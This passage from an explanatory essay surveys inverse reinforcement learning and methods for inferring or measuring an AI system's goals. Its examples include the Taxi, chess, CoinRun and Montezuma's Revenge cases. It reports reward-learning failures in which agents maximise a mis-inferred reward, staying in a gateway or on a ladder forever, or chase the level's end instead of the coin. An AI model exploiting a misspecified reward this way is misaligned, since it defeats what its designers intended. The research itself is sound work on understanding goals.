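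The taxi study seems to support this view. Ziebart and colleagues gave their model each trip's destination, and it learned how drivers weigh road types and turns against each other. The learned weights look more like preferences than ends, since a driver who dislikes sharp left turns is not making the trip *in order to* avoid them.

Coherent preferences predict behaviour only if something connects them with actions. When a signalling fault sends a train to the wrong city, the passengers may have coherent preferences among cities, but nobody could discover them from the train's route. The taxi model makes this connection by assuming that drivers tend to reach their destinations at a low cost to themselves. It takes the driver's end as given, treating the destination as the place where costs stop, and infers preferences among the means of getting there.

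This suggests the opposite answer, that IRL requires a teleological premise. The rationality model is close to a quantitative version of the principle of rational action, in which better means to a goal in a given environment are more probable. The main difference is that the model is probabilistic, so an agent's use of a poor means is evidence against a goal but doesn't rule it out. Baker and colleagues say their model captures the essence of both Dennett's intentional stance and Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance.

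The version they tested is closer to the teleological stance in that it does not represent beliefs separately, because it assumes that the agent sees everything and believes what is true. Standard IRL often makes the same assumption. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes full knowledge would infer that this person wanted something else, such as a walk, since nobody who knew the café was closed would go there for a drink.

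Baker and colleagues outline how to add beliefs to the model. The observer can then explain the walk to the café as a means to a drink, given the agent's false belief that the café is open. Adding beliefs changes how the observer judges the means, but the observer still assumes that the action is a means to something. The same is true in Csibra and Gergely's account of how children come to understand beliefs.

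The best objection to the teleological answer is that an action can be evidence of a goal without being a means to it. Suppose the corridor robot flashes a blue light whenever its goal is on the left. The flash does not help the robot get there, but anyone who has learned the pattern can infer the goal from it. In general, an observer needs to know only how probable each action is under each goal. Baker and colleagues mention earlier methods that estimated these probabilities from large collections of observed actions, without assuming rationality.

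This shows that inferring a goal does not logically require the premise. But an observer can learn what the blue light means only by watching robots whose goals she already knows, and even then she cannot interpret an action she has never seen before. The rationality model is useful because it gives probabilities for new actions and new environments without such observations. IRL therefore needs a teleological premise when nobody knows the system's goals in advance, which is the usual reason for using it. IRL does not require the system to have mental states, although an IRL model can include them. Anyone who thinks, like Davidson, that a preference explains an action by showing how the action serves that preference can also call the premise intentional.

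### Imitating an agent and finding its objective

How strong the premise has to be depends on how researchers will use the reward function. Skalse distinguishes using IRL to imitate a person from using it to understand what they want. The inferred preferences have to match the person's true intentions as closely as possible for understanding, but for imitation they only have to help the learner copy the behaviour.

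Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why imitation is less demanding. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Suppose a taxi driver's reward for a trip is a weighted sum of its features, such as −2 for each mile on local roads and −1 for each left turn. A learner who matches the driver's local-road miles and left turns earns the same total reward. This would also be true if the weights were −1 and −5, so the learner does not need to know them.

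The guarantee depends on the choice of features. If drivers avoid a street because of its potholes and the features leave out potholes, a learner could match every feature and still drive down that street. If the features cover what the drivers care about, the weak form of the premise is enough. Simple copying does not need even the weak form, since an animator can reproduce the path of a stone rolling down a hill without assuming that the path is good for anything.

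Suppose the observer of the corridor robot also considers that it might have no goal and just drift left, stepping left with probability 0.88 wherever it is. Three steps to the left are as probable under this hypothesis as they are if the robot is heading for the left end. If the observer initially considered a goal on the left, a goal on the right and drift equally likely, she should now be only 50% sure that the robot has a goal on the left. Without the drift hypothesis, she would be 99.8% sure.

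Now suppose the robot's possible goal is a charger, and somebody moves it from the left end to the right end. A robot heading for the charger will step right with probability 0.88, and a drifting robot with probability 0.12. An observer who considers the two equally likely should put the probability of a step right at 0.5. She could justify 0.88 only by assuming that the robot had been going left *because* the charger was there, which is the strong form of the premise. If the robot then takes three steps to the right, she has evidence for that assumption, with a likelihood ratio of 403 to 1.

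Baker and colleagues describe a similar extension of their own model, in which an observer compares goal-based explanations of a movement with explanations that treat the moving thing as an inanimate object. Standard IRL excludes the second kind of explanation from the start, so even very high confidence in one goal over another is no evidence that the system has a goal.

The strong form is necessary to justify such predictions but not sufficient, as the cleaning robot with a trained habit of turning left showed. Skalse also proves that, even with the right rationality model, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so there is no guarantee that the inferred one will work in a new environment.

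Calling the result *the agent's* objective is a further step. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an aircraft pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. The blow protects the pilot, and evolution may have preserved such reflexes because they protect people. Both forms of the premise may therefore be true of the blow, yet it may reveal little about what the pilot values. Whether it does may depend on what happened in the pilot's mind beforehand, which an IRL algorithm does not observe.

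An inferred reward function may also treat a means as an end. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model with the correct objective could do better, but small errors elsewhere in it could cancel this advantage. Accurate predictions of everyday behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a model captures the purpose of that behaviour.

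Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, shows that this kind of mistake can have serious consequences. In one example, an agent waits 100 steps on average before it can enter a gateway. It gets a reward of −1 in the gateway and 20 on the next step, then returns to the start. Going through the gateway each time gives an average reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Researchers might infer a reward of +1 rather than −1 for the gateway, because people like to see the agent get there. Under the inferred reward, going through gives about 0.21 per step, but staying in the gateway gives 1 per step. An agent that maximises the inferred reward will stay there for ever, and its true reward will be −1 per step.

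Something similar happened when researchers trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They inferred rewards from people's choices between pairs of short clips, using an exponential rule like the one in the corridor example. A player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the trained program climbed to the top and stayed there. Van Roy thinks this happened because the researchers' choice model counted only the rewards within each clip, while people also choose clips for what they expect to happen next. He and Henrik Marklund proposed adding the estimated value of each clip's final state to the model. A preference for the ladder can then count as evidence that people value what the ladder leads to, if that is how they were judging the clips.

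## Can behaviour alone separate an agent's goals from its beliefs and its mistakes?

Van Roy could explain the failure in *Montezuma's Revenge* because he had an idea of how people judge video clips. Someone observing an unfamiliar agent may have to infer both what it wants and how it chooses its actions from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

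In their framework, a planner is any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce the agent's policy, but far too many pairs do.

### Four explanations of one chess player

Suppose Leah wins most of her chess games but often overlooks attacks by her opponent's knights. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and has a blind spot.

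A second explanation is that Leah wants to make exactly the moves she makes. Her reward function gives 1 to the move she would choose in each position and 0 to every other move, and her planner is greedy, meaning that it takes whichever move earns the most immediately. On this explanation, she never makes a mistake. A third explanation is that Leah wants nothing. Every outcome has a reward of 0, and her planner is indifferent, meaning that it would produce the same moves under any reward function.

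The fourth explanation is that Leah wants to lose but plans backwards. Her reward function is the reverse of the natural one, and her planner chooses the moves that the natural planner would choose for the opposite reward function. The two reversals cancel out, so in every position she plays the same move as she would with the natural reward function and planner.

How best to help Leah depends on which explanation is true. A friend should warn her about knights if the first is true, leave her alone if the second is true, and distract her if the fourth is true. If the third is true, nothing the friend does matters to her.

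Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is more general. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can return that policy whatever the reward function is. Without assumptions about the planner, even a complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. They also include a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper that cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function for which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

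### An agent that picks A 80% of the time

The same problem arises in the exponential model from the corridor example. Suppose an agent picks A over B 80% of the time, and nothing else depends on the choice. The odds are 4 to 1, so

β(R_A − R_B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

where R_A and R_B are the rewards and β is the agent's reliability. If β is 1, A is better by 1.39. If β is 0.5, the agent is less reliable, so A must be better by 2.77 to produce the same choices. If β is −1, the difference is −1.39, which means that the agent prefers B and tends to choose what it likes less.

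Watching a million more choices between A and B would make the 80% estimate more precise, but would not separate β from the difference in reward. Adding a third option, C, helps a little. If the agent also picks B over C 80% of the time, and β is the same for both choices, then the difference in reward between B and C equals that between A and B. The observer learns the relative sizes of the agent's preferences, but still not their direction.

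She could try to measure β using a choice whose rewards she thinks she knows. Suppose the agent takes £5 rather than nothing 88% of the time. Then β times the reward of £5 is about 2. If she sets the reward of £5 at one unit, β is 2 and A is better than B by 0.69 units, or about £3.50 if reward rises in proportion to money. But an agent that dislikes money and has a β of −2 would make the same choices. She rules that out by assuming that people want money, and no choice in her data supports that assumption.

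### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations, and "Leah wants to lose but plans backwards" looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach with a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation.

Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Leah's play takes 10,000 bits to write down. Running that planner on that reward function gives Leah's policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions, say 10,050 bits in total. The greedy and indifferent explanations can each be built from the policy with a few more instructions, so they take at most about 10,100 bits and are among the simplest explanations. Reversing the natural explanation takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed version is about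 as simple as the original.

This proof assumes that the programming language can express these steps briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the true explanation a one-symbol name, but only if they already knew that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complicated than the simplest ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to include such differences. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a full description of someone's behaviour does not contain a standard for calling part of it a mistake.

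This is the least secure part of their case. The shortest program for Leah's policy might store her wants and plan from them. The true explanation would then be nearly as short as the greedy and indifferent ones, and choosing the simplest explanation would produce a tie instead of favouring the wrong answer. A tie still wouldn't help an observer who has only her behaviour, particularly when one of the tied explanations reverses everything Leah wants.

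Other measures of simplicity are not clearly better. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself, so penalising slow programs does not exclude it. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated excludes the greedy and indifferent explanations, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some positions and the other in the rest.

### Are normative assumptions teleological?

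Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational.

Some of these assumptions are versions of the teleological premise. Its weak form is that the behaviour is a good means to the agent's end. This rules out the explanation that Leah wants to lose, because she wins most of her games. It does not rule out the explanation that she wants nothing, because if all outcomes are equally good, every move is an equally good means. The strong form, that the agent behaves as it does because the behaviour serves its end, does rule this out. If Leah would make the same moves whatever she wanted, she does not make them because they serve an end.

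Neither form rules out the greedy explanation that Leah's end is to make exactly these moves and that she makes them because they serve that end. Shah's utility function over histories has the same fault. To rule out the greedy explanation, an observer needs a different kind of assumption, about what people's ends are like. She might assume that chess players usually care more about results than about particular sequences of moves.

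The observer also has to decide which of Leah's choices are mistakes. If Leah often gives up her queen early, she may be misjudging the risk or she may enjoy exciting games. Calling the sacrifice a mistake assumes that her goal is to win, so the observer cannot identify the mistakes first and then infer the goal from her other choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits if no fact about Leah makes one of the explanations correct. But if something in her brain represents winning as desirable, "she wants to win" is a factual claim, and the theorem shows only that her behaviour is not enough evidence for it.

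### Trading beliefs against goals

An agent's goal can also be unclear even when it reasons perfectly, because the observer does not know what it believes. In a poker example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

Alice may call Bob's bet in poker because she wants money and, judging by the cards, expects to win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet calling is sensible under either explanation. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would first have to know what the parts of the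 procedure represent.

A woman comes to a fork where one path leads to coffee and the other to tea, and she goes left. She may want coffee and believe coffee is on the left, or want tea and believe tea is on the left. If an observer starts out considering both goals equally likely, and both beliefs equally likely whatever the goal, the two explanations are still equally likely after she turns left. The observer has learned that she wants coffee if she thinks coffee is on the left, but has learned nothing about her goal or her belief separately, and a hundred more left turns would not help. If the observer had instead been 90% sure from the start that she believed coffee was on the left, a single left turn would make it 90% likely that she wanted coffee.

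Changing the situation helps only if the two explanations then predict different behaviour. If the woman sees somebody swap the drinks, both explanations predict that she will go right. But if she reads and trusts a sign saying that coffee is on the left, she will go left if she wants coffee and right if she wants tea. Some experiments on language models also set the model's beliefs to help distinguish between its possible goals.

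Economists face this problem when they infer preferences from a series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with IRL and counts the unknowns. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, while the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that might explain it contain 321.

Researchers usually reduce the number of unknowns by fixing either the beliefs or the goal. Economists often assume "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from data and infer only the rewards. Rawat and Rust also describe a study that did the opposite. The researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and inferred what the players believed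 about how serve direction affects their chances. They also had to restrict the form these beliefs could take. The goal is unusually easy to guess in tennis, but an observer of an unfamiliar AI system may have no such starting point.

### Attributing a goal and a world together

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) studied what happens when an observer fixes neither. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist describes the system using a "teleo-environment", an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and sends inputs back. It also registers whether the system has succeeded, but the system cannot see this. The system need not actually be in this environment, which represents the world the theorist takes it to believe it is in.

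The theorist may attribute a teleo-environment, which treats an environment and a goal as a single unit, to the system if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding there at least once. McGregor and colleagues therefore vary the environment and goal together, whereas standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal.

They prove that every system fits some teleo-environment. If the system is deterministic, it also fits one in which its behaviour is the *only* best behaviour, because any departure from it makes success impossible. The twitching robot's behaviour meets this standard if the theorist supposes the robot believes it will fail forever unless it twitches. A system that acts at random can fit a teleo-environment in which its actions make no difference, but its behaviour is never the only best behaviour. An observer therefore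 cannot show that something is an agent just by finding a goal and a set of beliefs that fit what it does.

One of their examples shows how an observer who is mistaken about a system's goal can also misjudge its beliefs. Suppose a system's first move has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, the system enters environment X, and if it fails, the system enters environment Y, but the system cannot tell which one it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. A system that needs only one success should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who thought the system wanted its second move to succeed would conclude that it believed it was probably in Y, even though its evidence favours X by nine to one.

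McGregor and colleagues see the variety of possible attributions as a strength, because Dennett treated the intentional stance as a choice. They admit that their framework does not yet identify which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer involves limits on a system's memory and computation. Predicting behaviour requires that answer, because the belief attributed to the twitching robot is as useless for prediction as Shah's utility function.

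### What remains unclear with the right model

Even if the observer knows that the agent's beliefs are true and has the right rationality model, including the right β, behaviour does not determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no amount of data changes this.

The main reason is potential shaping, a change to the reward that starts by assigning any number Φ(s) to each state s. The reward for moving from s to s′ then increases by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state cancels the amount added when it entered.

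For example, a driver can get from home to work through a tunnel in two steps or by road in three. Each step has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The tunnel route is worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 and the road −2.71, so the driver takes the tunnel. Now let Φ be 5 for the tunnel and 0 everywhere else. Entering the tunnel earns −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and leaving it earns −1 − 5 = −6, so the route is still worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.9. The road is still worth −2.71. The driver takes the tunnel under both reward functions, so nobody could tell from the driver's behaviour which one was correct.

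Then the tunnel closes, and anyone who heads for it ends up back at home. The real driver takes the road. But if the inferred reward function gives 3.5 for the action of heading for the tunnel, an agent that maximises it will head for the closed tunnel for ever, receiving 3.5 each time with no later penalty to offset it.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability. For the agent that picks A 80% of the time, this gives −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B, a difference of 1.39. This reward function always fits perfectly because it restates the policy, just as the greedy explanation of Leah's moves does. When actions have later consequences, it also differs from the agent's true rewards.

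Skalse shows that, under the exponential rule, two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping or by moving reward between possible results of an action without changing its average. These changes do not affect how policies rank in the original environment, so an observer with the right model can rank every policy there, including ones the agent never followed. If she assumes perfect optimality instead, she can usually identify only the best policies.

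The guarantee does not hold in a new environment. If actions have even slightly different effects there, or if the discount factor changes, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour will differ in the new environment as much as two reward functions can. These are worst-case results, so they show that a badly wrong reward function fits the data, not that an algorithm will choose it. An observer of the driver would probably prefer a flat cost for each step to a large prize for entering a tunnel, but that preference is another assumption about people's goals.

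### How far a wrong model misleads

People do not follow any of the standard rationality models exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how far an agent can depart from the assumed model before the observer infers the wrong reward function. They used two tests, an easier one that checks whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and a harder one that checks whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

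An observer who assumes perfect optimality can be misled by any departure from it. If the observer instead assumes the exponential rule, the inferred reward function passes the easier test whenever the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every situation. It passes the harder test only if the agent does follow the exponential rule, though the agent's β can be any positive number, not just the assumed one. An observer who assumes that β is 1 when it is really 0.5 will infer differences half as large as the true ones, but in the right order. A negative β would reverse the order.

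Random slips therefore do much less harm than consistent biases. Leah passes most of the time, but in positions where she usually overlooks a knight, her most frequent move is a bad one. An observer using the exponential rule may conclude that she likes losing pieces to knights. The condition for passing the easier test is close to the principle of rational action, applied to the agent's most common choices.

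It can be worse for the observer to be wrong about what actions lead to or how much the agent discounts the future, because none of the three standard models then guarantees the right optimal policies. However small the error, the inferred reward function may be about as far from the true one as an unrelated function would be. Skalse and Abate found this after presuming in 2023 that a small error would do little harm. The observer may not notice the error, because an algorithm with a wrong model still produces an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward remains well defined in this case but need not be the agent's own.

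### Watching the agent in more environments

One way to narrow down the possible reward functions is to collect more varied observations. Anyone who watched the driver after the tunnel closed would reject the reward function that rewards heading for it. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. Some predictions are also safe when the reward function is uncertain, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same prediction.

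IRL can work well in practice when its assumptions are reasonable. Google researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They could reasonably assume that travellers were trying to reach their destinations and knew roughly what the roads were like.

Observing the agent in more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. If Leah wanted to lose but chose moves that worked against that goal, she would play the same moves in every tournament as if she wanted to win and chose moves that helped her do so.

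### Modelling biases and false beliefs

Another reply is to build known human failings into the planner, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this method infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. The paper also shows that the usual assumption of random error can lead to wrong inferences when people repeatedly make the same poor choice.

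Hyperbolic discounting, a bias in how people value delayed benefits, shows what a better planner can add. Suppose a man divides the value of a future benefit by one plus the delay in days. A lie-in is worth 10 to him, and the benefit of an exercise class is worth 15 but arrives a day later. Ten days ahead, the lie-in is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the class 15/12, or 1.25, so he books the class. On the morning itself, the lie-in is worth 10 and the class only 7.5, so he stays in bed. Ordinary discounting shrinks both values by the same factor for each day of delay, so it cannot reverse his preference.

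An observer who assumes random error and sees only the lie-ins will conclude that the man does not value exercise much. One who also sees the bookings and allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the bookings and the lie-ins. She still needs a normative assumption about which of them shows what he really wants. In the model, the assumption is that 10 and 15 are his true rewards and the discounting is a bias.

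Skalse reports that Chan and colleagues tested many such biases and found that a wrong model of the person could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Their paper, *Human irrationality* (2021), also gives an example in which a bias makes inference easier. A person near a dangerous hole could try to reach one of two rewards. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward was larger, so an observer would learn nothing about the rewards. An optimist would risk going for the larger one, but the observer can learn from this only if she knows that the person is an optimist.

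### Learning the planner from data

Researchers might avoid listing biases by having a neural network learn how people plan. Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), replacing the fixed planner with one that could adapt to the person's behaviour. This could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong biases. But a learnable planner only approximates planning, and they lost much more accuracy by using one than they gained. They recommended a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists know about biases.

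Their method did not avoid the impossibility theorem, because it relied on assumptions of its own. In an early version, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour. This starting point makes the method more likely to infer that an agent wants to win but has a blind spot than that it wants to lose but chooses actions that work against that goal. Researchers can instead train the planner on tasks where they already know what people want, then assume that people plan the same way on other tasks.

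More recent work weakens the assumption of rationality instead. A beginner's early choices may be poor because she is still finding out what works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer might infer such a learner's reward function from her behaviour. They assume either that her choices approach the exponential rule over time or that she has "no regret", meaning roughly that her average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy approaches zero over time. They prove that some methods of inference work under these assumptions, and that in other settings no guarantee is possible.

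Their observer needs to assume only that the learner's behaviour will become a good means to her end, not that it already is one. If a beginner loses at chess at first and gradually begins to win, this assumption favours the explanation that she wants to win, because someone who wanted to lose would be getting worse at losing.

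## Can goal pursuit be measured instead of assumed?

An observer who infers a chess beginner's goal from her improving play assumes that she has one. The observer of the corridor robot dropped this assumption by also considering that the robot might just drift left, and became far less sure that it had a goal. Several researchers have developed more general methods that treat "this system pursues a goal" as a hypothesis that can turn out to be wrong.

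A test of goal pursuit has to be one that a system can fail. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. But McGregor and colleagues proved that every system fits some teleo-environment, which suggests that consistency is weak evidence unless something limits the beliefs and goals an observer may attribute. Another approach is to test whether attributing a goal to the system predicts its behaviour better than some rival explanation does.

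### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two statistical models. The "device" model describes a system by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. The "agent" model describes it by what it is trying to maximise. The observer starts out considering the two equally likely, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

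where M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two models give to the observed actions.

The result depends on which description explains the behaviour more concisely, so a system can count as an agent without planning. One component of the Go program AlphaGo chooses moves by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A falling stone is better described mechanically, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not.

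Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent model has four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allows for an unknown rate of mistakes. In their device model, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead, which gives 24 possible situations. The observer must learn the device's rule from the data. When a situation first arises, the device model gives each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move in that situation, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third.

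In one trial, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The researchers scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower scores are better. The agent model scored 11.31 and the device model 18.16, a difference that gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device model scored 18.01 and the agent model 37.48. The device model also scored better when the triangle followed the walls, although a person might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them.

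The agent model won even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because simple reactions would rarely have led it there at all. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device model scored 64 (lower is better), which beat the 92 of an agent model with a single fixed goal but lost to the 30 of one that allowed occasional changes of goal. An observer may therefore miss a goal because she has considered the wrong kinds of goal. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither model predicted its moves well.

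The triangle had no goals in any of these trials, because the researchers chose its path. Odds of 940 to 1 therefore support only the weak form of the teleological premise. The comparison still improves on Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, because the end must be one of four that the observer listed in advance and must predict better than a rival. It supports the strong form, that the behaviour occurs because it serves the end, only if the device model includes the other ways the behaviour might have arisen.

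A sufficiently general device model is hard to build without also including agents. Orseau and colleagues consider a version that contains every possible computer program and favours short ones. Some of these programs consist of a goal and instructions for pursuing it, so every agent is also a device with a slightly longer description, and the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed amount. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem but may make everything look like an agent, because the agent model isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving goals a lower prior probability. The result therefore depends partly on the observer's choices, which they accept by calling their definition of agency "relative".

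### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a goal. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a model of a utility maximiser predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

To calculate it, a researcher first chooses a utility function. For each average utility the system could achieve, the researcher then finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. This adapts the principle that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes. For a single decision, these policies follow the exponential rule, each with a different reliability β. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

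score = max over β of E[log P_β(d)] − log(1/n).

Here d is the system's decision, n is the number of options, P_β(d) is the probability of that decision under the model, and E is an average over what the system actually does. If the system makes several decisions, the researcher adds up the differences.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model then predicts the same 80%. The average log probability that the model assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum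 for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 because no value of β predicts its choices better than chance. But if the researcher only puts the cheese on the left, this mouse scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that follows the cheese. The score can distinguish a habit from pursuit of the cheese only if the cheese moves, just as an observer has to move the cleaning robot's charger. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the conditions in which they measure it.

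A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident, and they add that a researcher could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Neither score shows whether the mouse dislikes cheese or, as Leah might, wants it and plans backwards.

If researchers do not know the utility function, they can choose some variables, such as the system's position, and search for the utility function of those variables that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The system has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge.

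The first experiment varied how often the system moved at random. As the rate rose from 10% to 90% and the behaviour became less organised, the score for the environment's actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0, and the highest score that a small neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09. At the 10% rate, the function the network found scored more than ten times as high as the actual reward. A utility function can therefore predict the behaviour well, and so score highly, without being the objective the system was following.

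Next, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The system still behaved optimally, but the score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of goal pursuit when many policies would succeed. The scores the network found stayed between 32 and 36. The system always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

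The method limits the problem of the twitching robot by excluding some goals. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any policy that never chooses at random can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend using variables that the actions affect, such as positions, instead of the actions. The score is uninformative about a language model if the only available variable is the text it writes, because that text consists of the model's own actions. The score can also be misleadingly low if researchers leave out the variable that the system is trying to affect.

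They also prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as the score for the later one. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting to see whether the system achieves it. But they cannot tell from the score which outcome the system pursues for its own sake. If Miriam's booking affects her risk of flu only by getting her vaccinated, her score for being vaccinated will be at least as high as her score for avoiding flu.

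This method, like that of Orseau and colleagues, tests the weak form of the premise. It compares goal pursuit with random choice, which is an easier rival to beat than a device that follows a simple rule. The circling triangle is far from random, so it might score well if the variables included its position at each moment.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, look for the reason behind an action by asking what the agent would do if it could get the outcome without that action. They define an agent as intending to cause an outcome if some other action, when guaranteed to produce the same outcome, would be at least as good for the agent as the one it took.

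In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £100,000 and the garage is worth £20,000 to him, so the fire leaves him £80,000 better off. If he could get the payment without a fire, he would be £100,000 better off, so he intends the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, not starting the fire would still gain him nothing, so he does not intend to destroy the car. By the same test, a robot that fetches coffee intends the necessary steps, such as getting the beans, because it would skip any step that was going to happen without it.

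The test resembles Sehon's questions about the driver at the service station, but those questions could not identify her reason if either fuel or coffee alone would have been enough to make her stop. Ward and colleagues allow for several reasons by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if already secured, would make another action just as good. The driver intends to get both fuel and coffee if she would drive on only when she already had both.

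Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on its beliefs. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle this way, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Researchers usually cannot see what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when researchers guarantee that outcome, and no smaller set of outcomes would explain the change.

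Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system would maximise its expected utility after every possible change to its environment, and would change its policy only to gain strictly more utility. This is a strong assumption about rationality. They acknowledge that without it, a very wide range of systems that adapt to changes can count as having intentions under the behavioural definition.

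One application is to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on normal levels still went to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this definition it had intended to get the coin.

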